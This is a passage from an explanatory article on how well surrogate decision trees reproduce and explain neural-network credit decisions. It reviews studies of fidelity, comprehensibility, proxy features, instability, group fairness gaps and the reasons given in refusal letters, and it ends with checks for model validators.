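| Explain | Say which facts would have to change for a different result | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Discover | Find what is unusual about the exceptions in a group | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

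The last task is the closest to a validator's search for odd refusals, and it showed the largest gap between groups. Data-mining experts got 89% of these questions right and students got 64%. A bank that tests its tree on its own data scientists will therefore overestimate how well other staff will follow it.

The length of the path needed to answer a question had the strongest effect. In the classify task, the researchers made 18 comparisons in which only this length changed. People took significantly more time on the longer path in 13 of them and found it harder in 16, but they didn't make more mistakes. Adding leaves elsewhere in the tree mattered less, and made little difference when the answer was near the top. But when respondents rated the difficulty of 11 whole trees, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, compared with 0.57 for depth.

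The way a tree looks can matter as much as its size. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92. They preferred a drawn tree to indented plain text by 2.31, though the survey had used that style of drawing throughout, which probably helped it. They preferred meaningful names for the facts to arbitrary ones by 1.54. A lender that cuts its tree to four leaves but prints it as text full of database codes may therefore lose the benefit of the smaller size.

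The study didn't find the size at which people give up, because the average rating for every tree was below "difficult to comprehend". It also didn't test the kind of data lenders use, since every fact about the animals except the number of legs was yes-or-no. Piltaver and colleagues recommend repeating the work in fields with many numerical facts, such as bank loans.

### Trees, tables and points

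A lender can also write out a tree's rules as a table, with a column for each fact and a row for each rule. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested business students who had never used any of these formats. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were fastest, most accurate and most confident with tables in which each case matches exactly one row.

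In another study from 2011, which Piltaver and colleagues summarise, 50 students compared pairs of models and found trees easier to understand than lists of rules. That study collected opinions rather than measuring performance, so the two don't really conflict. *RuleMatrix* (2018), a paper on displaying rules, concludes that there is no consensus on whether trees are the best format.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a test in which 66 undergraduates used several kinds of rule model to make predictions. They took less than half as long to understand and apply the most concise kind as they did two of the others. They were least accurate with an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones does. The paper suggests that the "else-if" wording confused them, but it didn't test this.

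*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) comes closer to lending. Its participants, who included finance and risk professionals and AI researchers, read loan and fraud models in four forms. When asked how a given condition affected the prediction, they gave correct answers 92% to 100% of the time, but the groups differed in which forms they would use. The finance group chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and points-based forms in 29%, while the AI researchers chose points in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. The format developers like best may therefore be a poor choice for the credit department, even if everyone can read it.

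### Following the tree and predicting the network

In all these experiments, people read the model that produced the answers. With a surrogate tree, the network makes the decisions, so readers may understand the tree perfectly and still be wrong about the network.

Suppose the tree agrees with the network on a share f of applicants, and a reader works out the tree's decision correctly for a share r. If the reader's mistakes are independent of the tree's, the reader predicts the network's decision correctly for a share fr + (1 − f)(1 − r) of applicants. The second term covers the cases where the two mistakes cancel out. If f is 83% and r is 95%, the reader is right for about 80% of applicants, only ten points better than always answering "approve" for a network that approves 70% of them.

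Di Castro and Bertini tested a display for surrogate trees on five master's and PhD students with long experience of machine learning. After practising on a simple dataset about flowers, the students used the display to describe a model trained on FICO's credit data. Two spent nearly an hour on this and drew what the researchers considered significant conclusions about how the data related to the model's decisions. But the study had no comparison group and did not test whether the students could predict the model's decisions on new applicants. It shows that experts can use the display, but provides little evidence on whether the display gives them a correct picture of the model.

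People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), several thousand people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two facts or eight, and only some people could see its weights. Those who could see the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output, but they were no better at following it when that would have helped them. People who could see the weights were also worse at spotting and correcting the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

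These were simple linear models, so the finding may not carry over to trees. If it does, a surrogate tree would make matters worse in one way. A small tree will rarely have a separate leaf for a mistake the network makes on one applicant in 200, so a loan officer who relies on the tree won't see the mistake.

A tidy tree might also make people trust the network more than they should, though the evidence on this is thin. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) argues that, other things being equal, longer explanations may be more convincing than shorter ones. In its crowdsourced test, about 3,000 judgements showed no strong preference for simple rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some subjects. *Beyond the Black Box*, a theoretical paper on how people work with AI, reports mixed evidence on whether explanations stop people relying on AI too much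 or too little.

To settle the question for surrogate trees, researchers would have to show people equally tidy trees with different fidelity and see whether their trust differed. It probably wouldn't differ much, because a drawing of a tree doesn't show its fidelity. The tree that matched the Taiwanese credit card network on only 25.3% of real clients had a first question with a threshold as precise as a good tree's. A lender can reduce the risk of misplaced trust by printing the fidelity on held-back applicants beside the tree. Di Castro and Bertini's display gives the fidelity of each leaf, so a reader can see which rules are unreliable.

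### Choosing a size for a particular reader

Di Castro and Bertini's tool has a slider that cuts the tree back to whatever fidelity the user will accept. Their figures for a neural network on the FICO data show how much fidelity each cut loses. The leaf counts below follow from the node counts, since a tree of yes-or-no questions has one more leaf than it has questions.

| Maximum depth | Nodes | Leaves | Fidelity |
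|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 101 | 51 | 94.2% |
| 8 | 203 | 102 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 291 | 146 | 99.3% |
| 14 | 325 | 163 | 100% |

The first 51 leaves give a fidelity of 94.2%, the next 51 add 3.5 points, and the last 61 add 2.3. Di Castro and Bertini don't mention testing the trees on held-out applicants, so some of the later gains may not hold for new applicants. The smallest of these trees has more than four times as many leaves as the largest tree in the animal study.

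To choose a tree size, a developer needs to know how well readers follow trees of each size, as well as how faithful those trees are to the model. *How Simple Can It Get?* plots the gain in perceived ease against the loss in predictive performance for each simplified form. For surrogate trees, the developer can replace predictive performance with fidelity and, preferably, measure readers' accuracy as well as perceived ease. The developer would grow trees of several sizes, measure each one's fidelity on held-back applicants, and test them with people who do the job in question.

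Suppose a lender gives validators and call-centre staff a timed test on new applicants, then uses the formula above to calculate how often each group would predict the network's decision correctly.

| Leaves | Fidelity | Validators read the tree correctly | Validators predict the network | Call-centre staff read the tree correctly | Call-centre staff predict the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
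| 4 | 83% | 98% | 82% | 95% | 80% |
| 8 | 89% | 97% | 87% | 85% | 77% |
| 16 | 92% | 95% | 88% | 78% | 74% |
| 32 | 94% | 88% | 83% | 65% | 63% |

The validators do best with 16 leaves and the call-centre staff with four. With 32 leaves, the call-centre staff would do worse than if they ignored the tree and always answered "approve". The validators do nearly as well with eight leaves as with 16, so the lender might prefer the smaller tree if the validators also have to remember it or explain it to a committee.

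The two groups can use related trees. If the developer makes the four-leaf tree by pruning the 16-leaf one, both trees start with the same questions, and a validator can see exactly which details the call-centre staff's tree leaves out.

The lender might also decide that 80% isn't good enough for call-centre staff, who talk to customers. No tree in the table would then suit them, at least as a printed chart. But software could show them one question at a time, without the whole tree. With that software, the length of the path would matter more than the number of leaves, and a balanced 32-leaf tree would take only five questions.

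## Can a tree that matches well still give the wrong reasons?

Yes, because fidelity compares only outputs, and two models can reach the same output in different ways. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) points out that for any model and any data set, some decision tree reproduces the model's decision on every case in the data set. That tree may still give different decisions from the model for everyone outside the data set, and a different data set may give a different tree.

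A dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, shows what can go wrong. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin (2018) objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this didn't show that COMPAS uses race. Age and criminal history both correlate with race, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so race may have stood in for something the linear model couldn't express.

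### Facts that stand in for other facts

A surrogate tree can match a network's decisions closely while using a feature the network never sees. Suppose a network refuses people with thin credit files, based on the length of their credit history, their number of accounts and the time since they last opened one. It never receives their ages, but the analyst's data set includes them. Of 1,000 applicants, the network refuses 190 of the 200 who are under 25, and 10 of the 800 who are older. A tree with the single question "under 25?" agrees with the network on 980 people, or 98%. If no single question about the credit file does as well, the tree-building algorithm will choose age.

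A reader of this tree would conclude that the lender refuses people for being young, which US law forbids in most circumstances. The tree correctly shows that young people rarely get loans from this lender, but it gives the wrong reason. Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

Leaving age out of the tree's inputs would remove this mistake but not the general problem, because two facts that the network does receive can also stand in for each other. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give the extreme case, in which two facts are perfectly correlated. The black box uses only the second and the explanation uses only the first, yet they agree on every case. If the two facts later become independent and each condition holds for half the population, agreement drops from 100% to 50%.

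The remedy is to break the correlation on purpose. Lakkaraju and colleagues consider many small shifts in the population, each changing only a few facts, and look for the explanation with the highest fidelity under the worst shift. For models that output numbers, they prove that if the average worst-case error is at most 1 percentage point, then changing any one fact slightly moves the explanation's output and the black box's output by amounts that differ by at most 2 points on average. Ordinary fidelity gives no such guarantee. In their tests on data from healthcare, criminal justice and education, the new explanations were much more robust to shifts than those from LIME and SHAP, and matched the black box at least as well on the original population.

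They used linear models and sets of if-then rules, not trees. An analyst fitting a tree could probably get some of the same benefit by adding copies of real applicants to the fitting sample, each with one or two facts changed. This also supports drawing each fact separately, as TREPAN does, which lets the algorithm detect which of two correlated facts the network responds to.

### The order of the questions

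The order of the questions in a tree can be arbitrary, but people who read from the top naturally take the first question to be the most important.

Suppose a network refuses only people who have both a missed payment and high debts. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 have a missed payment, 300 have high debts, and 100 have both. One tree splits on missed payments first, then splits the applicants who have one by debts. Another splits on debts first, then on missed payments. The two trees give the same answer for every possible applicant, and since both first splits reduce impurity by the same amount, the algorithm's splitting criterion does not favor either.

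The usual measure of importance in a tree doesn't help. It credits each question with how much it reduces Gini impurity, which starts at 0.18. Asking about missed payments first lowers the impurity to 0.133, and then asking about debts lowers it to zero, so debts get 74% of the credit and missed payments 26%. In the other tree, the percentages are reversed. A reader who judges importance by a question's position and a reader who uses this measure would name different facts as more important, and both would be wrong, because the network treats both facts equally.

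McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) show in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* that different trees often make identical predictions. They listed all the small trees that predicted re-arrest almost as well as the best one. Even after they dropped trees with obviously redundant questions, about 3,900 remained on average, and these made only about 2,100 distinct sets of predictions. They fitted these trees to real outcomes, but different trees that copy a network can also make identical predictions.

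Their remedy is to rewrite the tree as a minimal logical rule, in which the order of the facts doesn't matter. Both twin trees give the rule "refuse if there is a missed payment and debts are high." An analyst can instead use an importance measure that depends only on outputs, such as SHAP, or shuffle one fact among the applicants and count how many decisions change. Both measures would rate the two facts equally here.

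Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, warn that the rewriting method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and can wrongly judge whether two trees are twins unless the analyst respects two conditions. These problems matter little for trees small enough to read, because a computer can compare the trees on every combination of answers. Two trees with eight leaves each have at most 14 different questions between them, which gives at most 16,384 combinations.

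### A different tree each time

Two analysts who study the same network with the same software can get different trees because their fitting samples differ. If two questions are almost equally good, a few cases can determine which one the algorithm chooses. Everything below that question then changes too, because the algorithm is dividing different groups.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how often this happens. They trained a random forest on each of eight data sets and fitted 100 trees to each unchanged forest, generating new cases every time. Each tree had up to five questions on a path. One method used a fixed number of generated cases, nine times the size of the training data. The other, their own, kept generating cases at each question until the choice was clear, up to a limit of 500,000. The table gives the results for five of the data sets.

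| Data set | Different trees out of 100, fixed sample | Different trees out of 100, stabilised | Appearances of the commonest stabilised tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model failures | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Red wine quality | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

The two kinds of tree matched the forests about equally well, agreeing with them on roughly 80% or more of cases. An analyst who looked only at fidelity would not notice the instability.

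The method treats each choice of question as a statistical test. It compares the best question with each rival and estimates the probability that a new sample would reverse their order. If that probability is too high, it calculates how many more cases it needs. Suppose that with 10,000 cases there is a 25% chance that a rival would rank higher in a new sample, and the analyst will accept 10%. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 0.674 and 1.282, so the sample has to grow by a factor of (1.282 / 0.674)², to about 36,000. The method then generates the extra cases and repeats the test.

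When two possible questions are almost equally good, choosing the same one every time can take a very large sample. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues had to allow a million cases per question before all 100 trees came out the same. The depression data covered only 836 patients, but some questions used the full 500,000 generated cases. Small risks also add up over a whole tree. If each of 31 questions has a 95% chance of coming out the same, the entire tree does so only about 20% of the time.

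They counted two trees as different if even a single threshold differed, so some of the 100 trees may have given nearly the same explanation, for example with income thresholds of £20,100 and £20,400. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues kept each forest fixed, so they did not test whether retraining it on slightly different people would have changed the tree. The retrained Titanic networks described earlier suggest that retraining can have this effect.

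A stable tree can still give a lender the wrong reasons. The tree that splits on age would probably come out the same every time it was fitted.

### Good on average, poor for some

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the four-leaf tree agreed with the network on 83% of them. But the tree approved 85 of the 300 people the network refused, so its fidelity among refused applicants was only 72%.

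A tree that is accurate on average can also have one inaccurate leaf. In *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024) argue that the public will read every leaf as a rule, so a tree is only as good as its worst leaf. They define a tree's leaf accuracy as the lowest accuracy in any of its leaves. On one data set, two trees had similar overall accuracy, but their leaf accuracies on new cases were 57.1% and 86.5%.

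Nemecek and colleagues built the better tree with an exact search that maximises the accuracy of the worst leaf. Across a standard set of benchmarks, this raised leaf accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with CART. The search could run for up to eight hours on eight processor cores for each tree, and the shallow trees themselves lost some overall accuracy. The study compared the trees' predictions with real outcomes, not a black box's decisions. The same definition works for fidelity if the network's decisions replace the outcomes, but the gain may not be 7 points.

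A tree can also match the network poorly for one group of people while its overall fidelity stays high. If it agrees with the network on only 60% of a group that makes up 5% of applicants, but on 92% of other applicants, its overall fidelity is still 90.4%. The general cause is that a single model fitted to a mixed population leans towards the largest group, according to *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a review of statistical methods (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026).

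Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four data sets, comparing racial groups in two and men with women in the others. They subtracted the fidelity of the worst-matched group from the average fidelity. For sparse trees that copied neural networks, the results were:

| What the network predicted | Groups | Gap between the average and the worst group |
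|---|---|---|
| Whether a law student passes the bar exam | Five racial groups | 11.5 points |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Men and women | 1.1 points |
| Whether a patient dies in intensive care | Men and women | 1.1 points |
| Whether a defendant reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.9 points |

Large gaps between groups are possible but not inevitable. The worst-matched group was not always the smallest, so a validator can't rely on group size to find it. Balagopalan and colleagues also tried including equal numbers from each group in the fitting sample, but this didn't reliably narrow the gaps and in one case widened them substantially.

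These gaps matter to anyone who uses a tree to check a network for discrimination. Suppose the network approves 70% of one group and 50% of another, while the tree approves 68% and 60%. The network's gap is 20 points and the tree's is 8, so the tree makes the network look much fairer than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two gaps always equals the difference between the tree's average errors for the two groups. Here the tree approves 2 points too few in the first group and 10 too many in the second, which accounts for the 12-point difference between the gaps. These errors can cancel out, so a tree could get the gap right and still be wrong about many individuals.

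### When the network or the applicants change

A surrogate tree describes one network and one population, and both change. After retraining, the network may score the same people differently, so the tree needs refitting and retesting. This is simple if a bank retrains the network once a year. But as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, when an AI model updates itself as new data arrive, it's unclear what counts as a model change under the supervisory guidelines. A bank with such a model would have to refit the tree on a fixed schedule, or whenever fidelity fell below a set level.

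A change in the applicants is easier to overlook, because the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose the lender with the thin-file network starts advertising to people who recently arrived from abroad, and receives 300 more applications from people over 25 with thin files. The network refuses them all and the tree approves them all, so fidelity falls from 98% to 75%.

*ShapShift* (2026) uses the leaves of a surrogate tree to work out why a model's average prediction has changed. Suppose 70% of applicants used to reach a leaf where the network's default probabilities averaged 5%, and 30% reached one where they averaged 20%, for an overall average of 9.5%. A year later the shares are 60% and 40%, and the average in the second leaf has risen to 24%, so the overall average is 12.6%. Of the 3.1-point rise, 1.5 points come from more people reaching the riskier leaf, which the tree can explain. The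 other 1.6 points come from within that leaf, where applicants have changed in ways the tree's splits don't capture.

According to *ShapShift*, trees grown with Gini impurity often leave too much of the change unexplained to be useful, because the algorithm isn't designed to minimise the unexplained part. The paper therefore changes how the tree is grown. A lender that only wants a warning can keep its ordinary tree and monitor the leaf averages, since a large change in one while the network stays the same means the tree is missing something.

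### How far testing can help

Defenders of surrogate trees can reply that the analyst can measure all these errors by querying the network again. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives formulas for how many cases such measurements need. Under a standard calculation, estimating a fidelity of around 90% to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes only about 3,500 cases. Doing this separately for eight leaves takes about 28,000.

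A lender can run each applicant through both the tree and the network and discard the tree's explanation whenever they disagree. Rudin argues that a tree with 90% fidelity is wrong a tenth of the time, and that people who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it at all. This is too pessimistic about outputs, because the lender can tell when the tree's output is wrong.

Even when both models refuse an applicant, the tree may cite age when the network responded to a thin credit file. This can be tested by changing one fact about the applicant at a time and watching the network's output, but changing one fact alone may create an impossible applicant, whose score means little. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that no generally accepted measure exists of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

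People can deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading, so a validator should fit their own tree instead of relying on one from the developer or vendor.

### Comparing the copy with what happened

Surrogates can also expose problems in the black box. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fits two simple models to the same facts about the same people, one to copy a risk score and the other to predict actual outcomes. Where the two models differ, the score may depend on some fact in a way that the outcomes don't support. The method needs only a data set with scores and outcomes, so an outsider can use it without querying the black box.

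They first tried it on scores whose workings were partly known. The Chicago police published 16 facts about people on a list of those at risk of involvement in a shooting, and stated that the score used only eight of them. The copy gave weight to those eight and practically none to the others, which included race and sex. This is encouraging because the unused facts were useful to the model of real outcomes. A copy can pick out the facts a score uses when the data include them.

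They then applied the method to loans that the online lender Lending Club made between 2007 and 2011. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than it did later. The copy of Lending Club's score showed a much weaker effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender may have updated its model cautiously, with a delay. If so, the comparison revealed a weakness that a copy alone would not have shown.

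On COMPAS, the copy rated black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes justified. Tan and colleagues deliberately include race in their copies because a score can be biased even when race is not an input. This is a reasonable answer to Rudin on how a score treats a group, but not on which facts it uses.

They also devised a test for missing facts. If the data lack something that the score uses and that helps predict outcomes, both simple models should make larger errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores. The COMPAS correlation is weak, but even a random forest could get no closer than about 2 points to the COMPAS score on its 10-point scale. ProPublica's data therefore probably lacked some of what COMPAS uses, and race is most likely to stand in for something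 else when such facts are missing.

Tan and colleagues used additive models, which give each fact its own curve, because curves are easier to subtract from each other than trees. A lender with a surrogate tree can do something simpler and compare the network's average prediction for each leaf with the share of past borrowers there who defaulted. If the network predicts 8% but 13% defaulted, it is underestimating the risk of those borrowers. The comparison works only for people who received loans.

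### Checks for a validator

Before relying on a surrogate tree, a validator should:

1. Measure fidelity on real applicants whom the analyst did not use to build the tree, and compare it with the result of approving everyone. Repeat this for refused applicants alone, and for those near the cut-off.
2. Measure fidelity in every leaf. A leaf with 25 held-back applicants gives a very rough figure, so generate more cases for it.
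3. Measure fidelity for each group that the law protects, where the lender has the data, and compare the gap in approval rates under the tree with the gap under the network.
4. Change each fact in the tree by itself for a sample of applicants, and see whether the network's output moves as the tree implies. Do the same for the facts that the tree leaves out.
5. Refit the tree many times on new samples and note which questions keep appearing. If they vary, enlarge the sample.
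6. Rewrite the tree as rules before ranking any facts, and rank them with a measure that depends only on outputs.
7. Compare the network's average prediction in each leaf with actual defaults.
8. Record which version of the network the tree describes. Repeat the first three checks after every retraining, and at regular intervals in between.

A tree that fails one check may still be useful. If one leaf matches badly, the analyst can split it further or print a warning on it. If two questions keep swapping places, the validator can report that the network uses both facts and that the data don't show which matters more. Failing the fourth check is more serious, because it means the tree names a fact that the network doesn't respond to. The analyst should remove that fact and refit, even if fidelity falls.

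## Can the tree tell an applicant why credit was refused?

A lender whose tree has passed these checks may be tempted to use it for refusal letters too, because the path to a leaf looks like a list of reasons. In the tree for the 1,000 applicants, someone with a missed payment and high debts follows two branches to "refuse", and a clerk could copy both conditions into the letter. A tree with eight leaves needs at most eight standard letters, and a lawyer can approve them all in advance.

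Even then, the clerk has to be careful, because a path can include facts that helped the applicant. In the first invented tree, someone with no missed payments and an income below £20,000 reaches the 10% leaf, which is above the 9.1% cut-off. Only the low income is a reason for the refusal. If software copied the whole path into a letter, the letter would wrongly list the applicant's record of paying on time as another reason.

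### The refusals that the tree misses

The lender owes an explanation to all 300 people the network refused, but the tree approves 85 of them, 25 with low debts and 60 with high debts. Their paths through the tree end in approval, so they give no reason for refusal. The lender can't cite "missed payment" from the tree's other branch either, because none of the 85 missed one. A larger tree would leave fewer such cases, but Di Castro and Bertini's tree needed 163 leaves to match their network completely.

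The other 215 applicants reach a refusal leaf, so the tree gives a reason, though it may not be the network's. The 120 with a missed payment and low debts would get letters citing the missed payment. But the network approved 80 other people who also had a missed payment and low debts, so something the tree leaves out must separate the two groups.

The missed payment probably mattered to most of the 120. Among people with low debts, the network refuses 5% of those without a missed payment and 60% of those with one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the network would have refused about 10 of the 120 anyway, and for them the letter would be wrong. The true number could well be higher, because people who miss payments often have other problems in their files. The tree can't show which of the 120 would have been refused anyway. Even where the missed payment did matter, some other fact may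 have mattered more, and a US lender isn't allowed to leave out a principal reason.

### Four other ways to explain one refusal

Take one of the 60 people with high debts and no missed payment. Her debts are 40% of her income of £30,000, and her credit history is two years long. The network gives her a 12% probability of default and refuses her. The tree would have approved her. Suppose the network would give these outputs if her debts or history were different and everything else stayed the same:

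| | 2 years of history | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts at 40% of income | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| Debts at 20% of income | 5% | 4% | 2.5% |
| No debts | 4.5% | 3.5% | 2% |

Four methods that work on the network itself would each produce an explanation for her, but they answer different questions.

| Method | Question | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | What accounts for the gap between her and a typical approved applicant? | Debts 4.5 points, history 3.5 points |
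| Points lost | How much does each fact cost her, compared with its best possible value? | History 9 points, debts 7.5 points |
| Counterfactual | What change would have led to approval? | Debts at 31% of income |
| Local tree | What rule does the network seem to follow for people like her? | Refuse if debts are above 31% of income and history is under six years |

SHAP compares the refused applicant with a reference, here an approved applicant with debts at 20% of income, ten years of history and an output of 4%. The refused applicant's output is 12%, so SHAP divides 8 points between debt and history. Changing debt to the refused applicant's level adds 2 points if history is still ten years (4% to 6%) and 7 points if history has already been changed to two years (5% to 12%). SHAP averages the two, which gives debt 4.5 points. The same calculation for history averages 1 and 6, which gives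 3.5 points.

Changing the comparison group can change which reason comes first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had a serious recent delinquency and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The delinquency lowered the applicant's score the most when the comparison group was a broad sample of people who had just passed. When the group was instead people who had passed despite similar delinquencies, and who were using 27% of their revolving credit on average, the applicant's revolving credit use lowered the score the most. The official commentary on the US rules allows more than one comparison group, so two lenders with the same model could honestly send the same person letters with different leading reasons.

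Sudjianto and Burakov also separate how much a fact changes an applicant's score from how much it helps predict default. Once a lender knows that someone has missed payments, heavy card use may add little information about default, even if it accounts for much of the gap in scores. An applicant therefore can't learn from SHAP whether her debts really make her a bad risk.

Counting points lost is standard practice with scorecards. The applicant in the first example lost 33 points on payment history. With a network, the analyst can change one fact at a time to its best value and record the fall in the output. This ranks history ahead of debts for this applicant, the reverse of SHAP's order. The two losses add up to 16.5 points, but setting both facts to their best values would lower the output by only 10, because each loss includes the effect of the two facts together. The losses can also add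 up to too little. If two entries in a file record the same late payment, correcting only one of them may barely change the output, and the method would not detect the late payment's effect.

Counterfactuals are the easiest to understand. If the network's output changes steadily between the figures in the table, debts at 31% of income would have brought it down to 8.9%, so paying off £2,700 would have been enough. She would also have been approved with a history of six years, but she can reach that only by waiting four more years. The lender has to choose which of these to put in the letter.

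With real models, the list of changes can be long. Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, generated counterfactuals for 5,000 applications in FICO's data on home equity loans, which has 22 facts about each applicant. They searched for the smallest total change that would reverse each decision, adjusting for how much each fact normally varies. On average, the counterfactuals changed 1.5 facts for a boosted model and 8.9 for a small neural network, though the two models were about equally accurate. Giving priority to the most important facts reduced the network's average only to 8.3. Some facts, such as the number of recent delinquencies, describe the past, so advising an applicant to change them is useless.

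The method most similar to a surrogate tree is a local tree, which is fitted around a single applicant. The best-known version, LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations), generates synthetic applicants similar to the real one, some approved and some refused by the model, and fits a tree to them. It gives the applicant's path through this tree as the reason for the decision. It also finds paths to the opposite decision that require few changes and uses them as counterfactuals.

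Because the tree covers only a small neighbourhood, it can pick up the combination of high debts and short history that the four-leaf tree missed. But its boundaries are still straight, so it can disagree with the network. Someone with debts at 35% of income and five years of history would get about 8.5% from this network and be approved, whereas the local rule would refuse them. The rule can also change from one run to the next, as a global tree can.

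### A stand-in model that gives other reasons

*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, presented at the University of Edinburgh's 2021 conference on credit scoring, shows how far a simple stand-in's reasons can differ from those of the model it imitates. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, who wrote it, all worked for the credit bureau Equifax, which sells the model that came out best. That model, NeuroDecision, is a neural network constrained so that each fact can push the score in only one direction, whatever else is in the applicant's file.

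Researchers built a NeuroDecision model from 30 facts about US consumers, and a logistic regression from the same 30 facts to stand in for it. Consumers who scored 400 on the network scored between 348 and 563 on the regression. The researchers then listed the top four reasons for points lost under each model, and the lists differed for 95% of consumers. For one person, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection, while the regression's was heavy use of bank cards. Card use wasn't among the network's top four reasons, so cutting back on it might not have improved that person's score.

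The 95% figure overstates the problem for surrogate trees because it counts lists as different when they contain the same reasons in a different order. In the worst printed example, where the two lists supposedly have nothing in common, both include 30-day delinquencies under slightly different names. The regression also seems to have been fitted to borrowers' defaults, not to the network's scores, so it wasn't a true surrogate. One fitted to the scores would probably have come closer. Still, the test gives good reason to be cautious about using one model to explain another's decisions.

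McBurnett and colleagues also applied SHAP to a network without the constraint, which scored subprime car loans. One consumer still owed almost all of an instalment loan, and SHAP ranked this as the most influential fact, but the network had raised the score because of it. A consumer who took it as a reason for a low score and paid down the loan would have lowered the score.

They blame the unconstrained network, not SHAP, and this seems right, because SHAP correctly described a badly behaved network. The mistake would be to send the consumer a "reason" that had counted in their favour, just as it would be to copy every condition on a tree's path into a letter.

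### Testing the explanation tools that lenders buy

The best independent evidence on explanations for individual refusals comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by FinRegLab, a US non-profit research group, and two researchers then at Stanford. Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the project. The team trained several credit card models on US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017 and picked 3,000 applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10%. Five companies that sell explanation tools, and the team itself using open-source software, then named the four main reasons for each refusal.

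Nobody knows the true reasons for a black-box model's decisions, so the team tested the tree's answers indirectly. One test checked whether the model had also refused the applicants most similar to the refused person on the four named facts. If it had approved many of them, something other than the four facts must have driven the refusal. Another test improved the four facts and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell. The team ran both tests on four randomly chosen facts for comparison.

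| Average result on the complex models | SHAP, ranked by how much each fact raised the risk | LIME | Random facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants whom the model approved | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted default after improving the four facts | −4 points | +1 point | 0 |
| Refused applicants approved after the improvement | 13% | 3% | 2% |

The first group of tools clearly found facts that mattered. LIME did little better than chance. Tools that ranked all SHAP values by size did worse than those that kept only the facts that had hurt the applicant. On a simple logistic regression, LIME did much better and beat SHAP in the second test.

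No one tested a surrogate tree, global or local. But a local tree is built in much the same way as LIME, so LIME's poor results suggest that a local tree may also do poorly. It might do better than LIME, though, because it can represent combinations of facts that LIME's straight-line formula can't.

Even tools from the best group often disagreed. On the complex models, two of them shared only 1.8 of their four reasons on average. Grouping closely related facts, such as different measures of late payment, raised this to 2.3. Refusal letters normally use broad categories, so applicants would not see some of the disagreement.

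The team also asked companies for a realistic set of changes that would get each person approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the proposals worked for 80% of applicants and involved eight changes on average. For the large neural network, they worked for 27% and involved 137 changes on average. One tool reached 73% on that network by proposing 538 changes per person. For more than a third of the applicants, the proposed changes shared no facts with the reasons the same company had given for the refusal.

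Some of the 3,000 were so far above the 10% threshold that no realistic change would have helped, and the models were less polished than those lenders use. The results still show that explaining a refusal is a separate task from advising the applicant. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project, concludes that some techniques are reliable but none is best for every purpose.

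### Reasons that don't help people object

A refused applicant may accept the decision and want to know how to do better, or may think the lender made a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on the first situation and neglected the second. It shows that counterfactuals and LIME are weak evidence of a mistake, even when the applicant's common sense is right.

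Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That is odd, and it suggests that the model is wrong about someone similar, though not necessarily about this applicant. Most models make some errors, so a bank could admit the error and still stand by the refusal.

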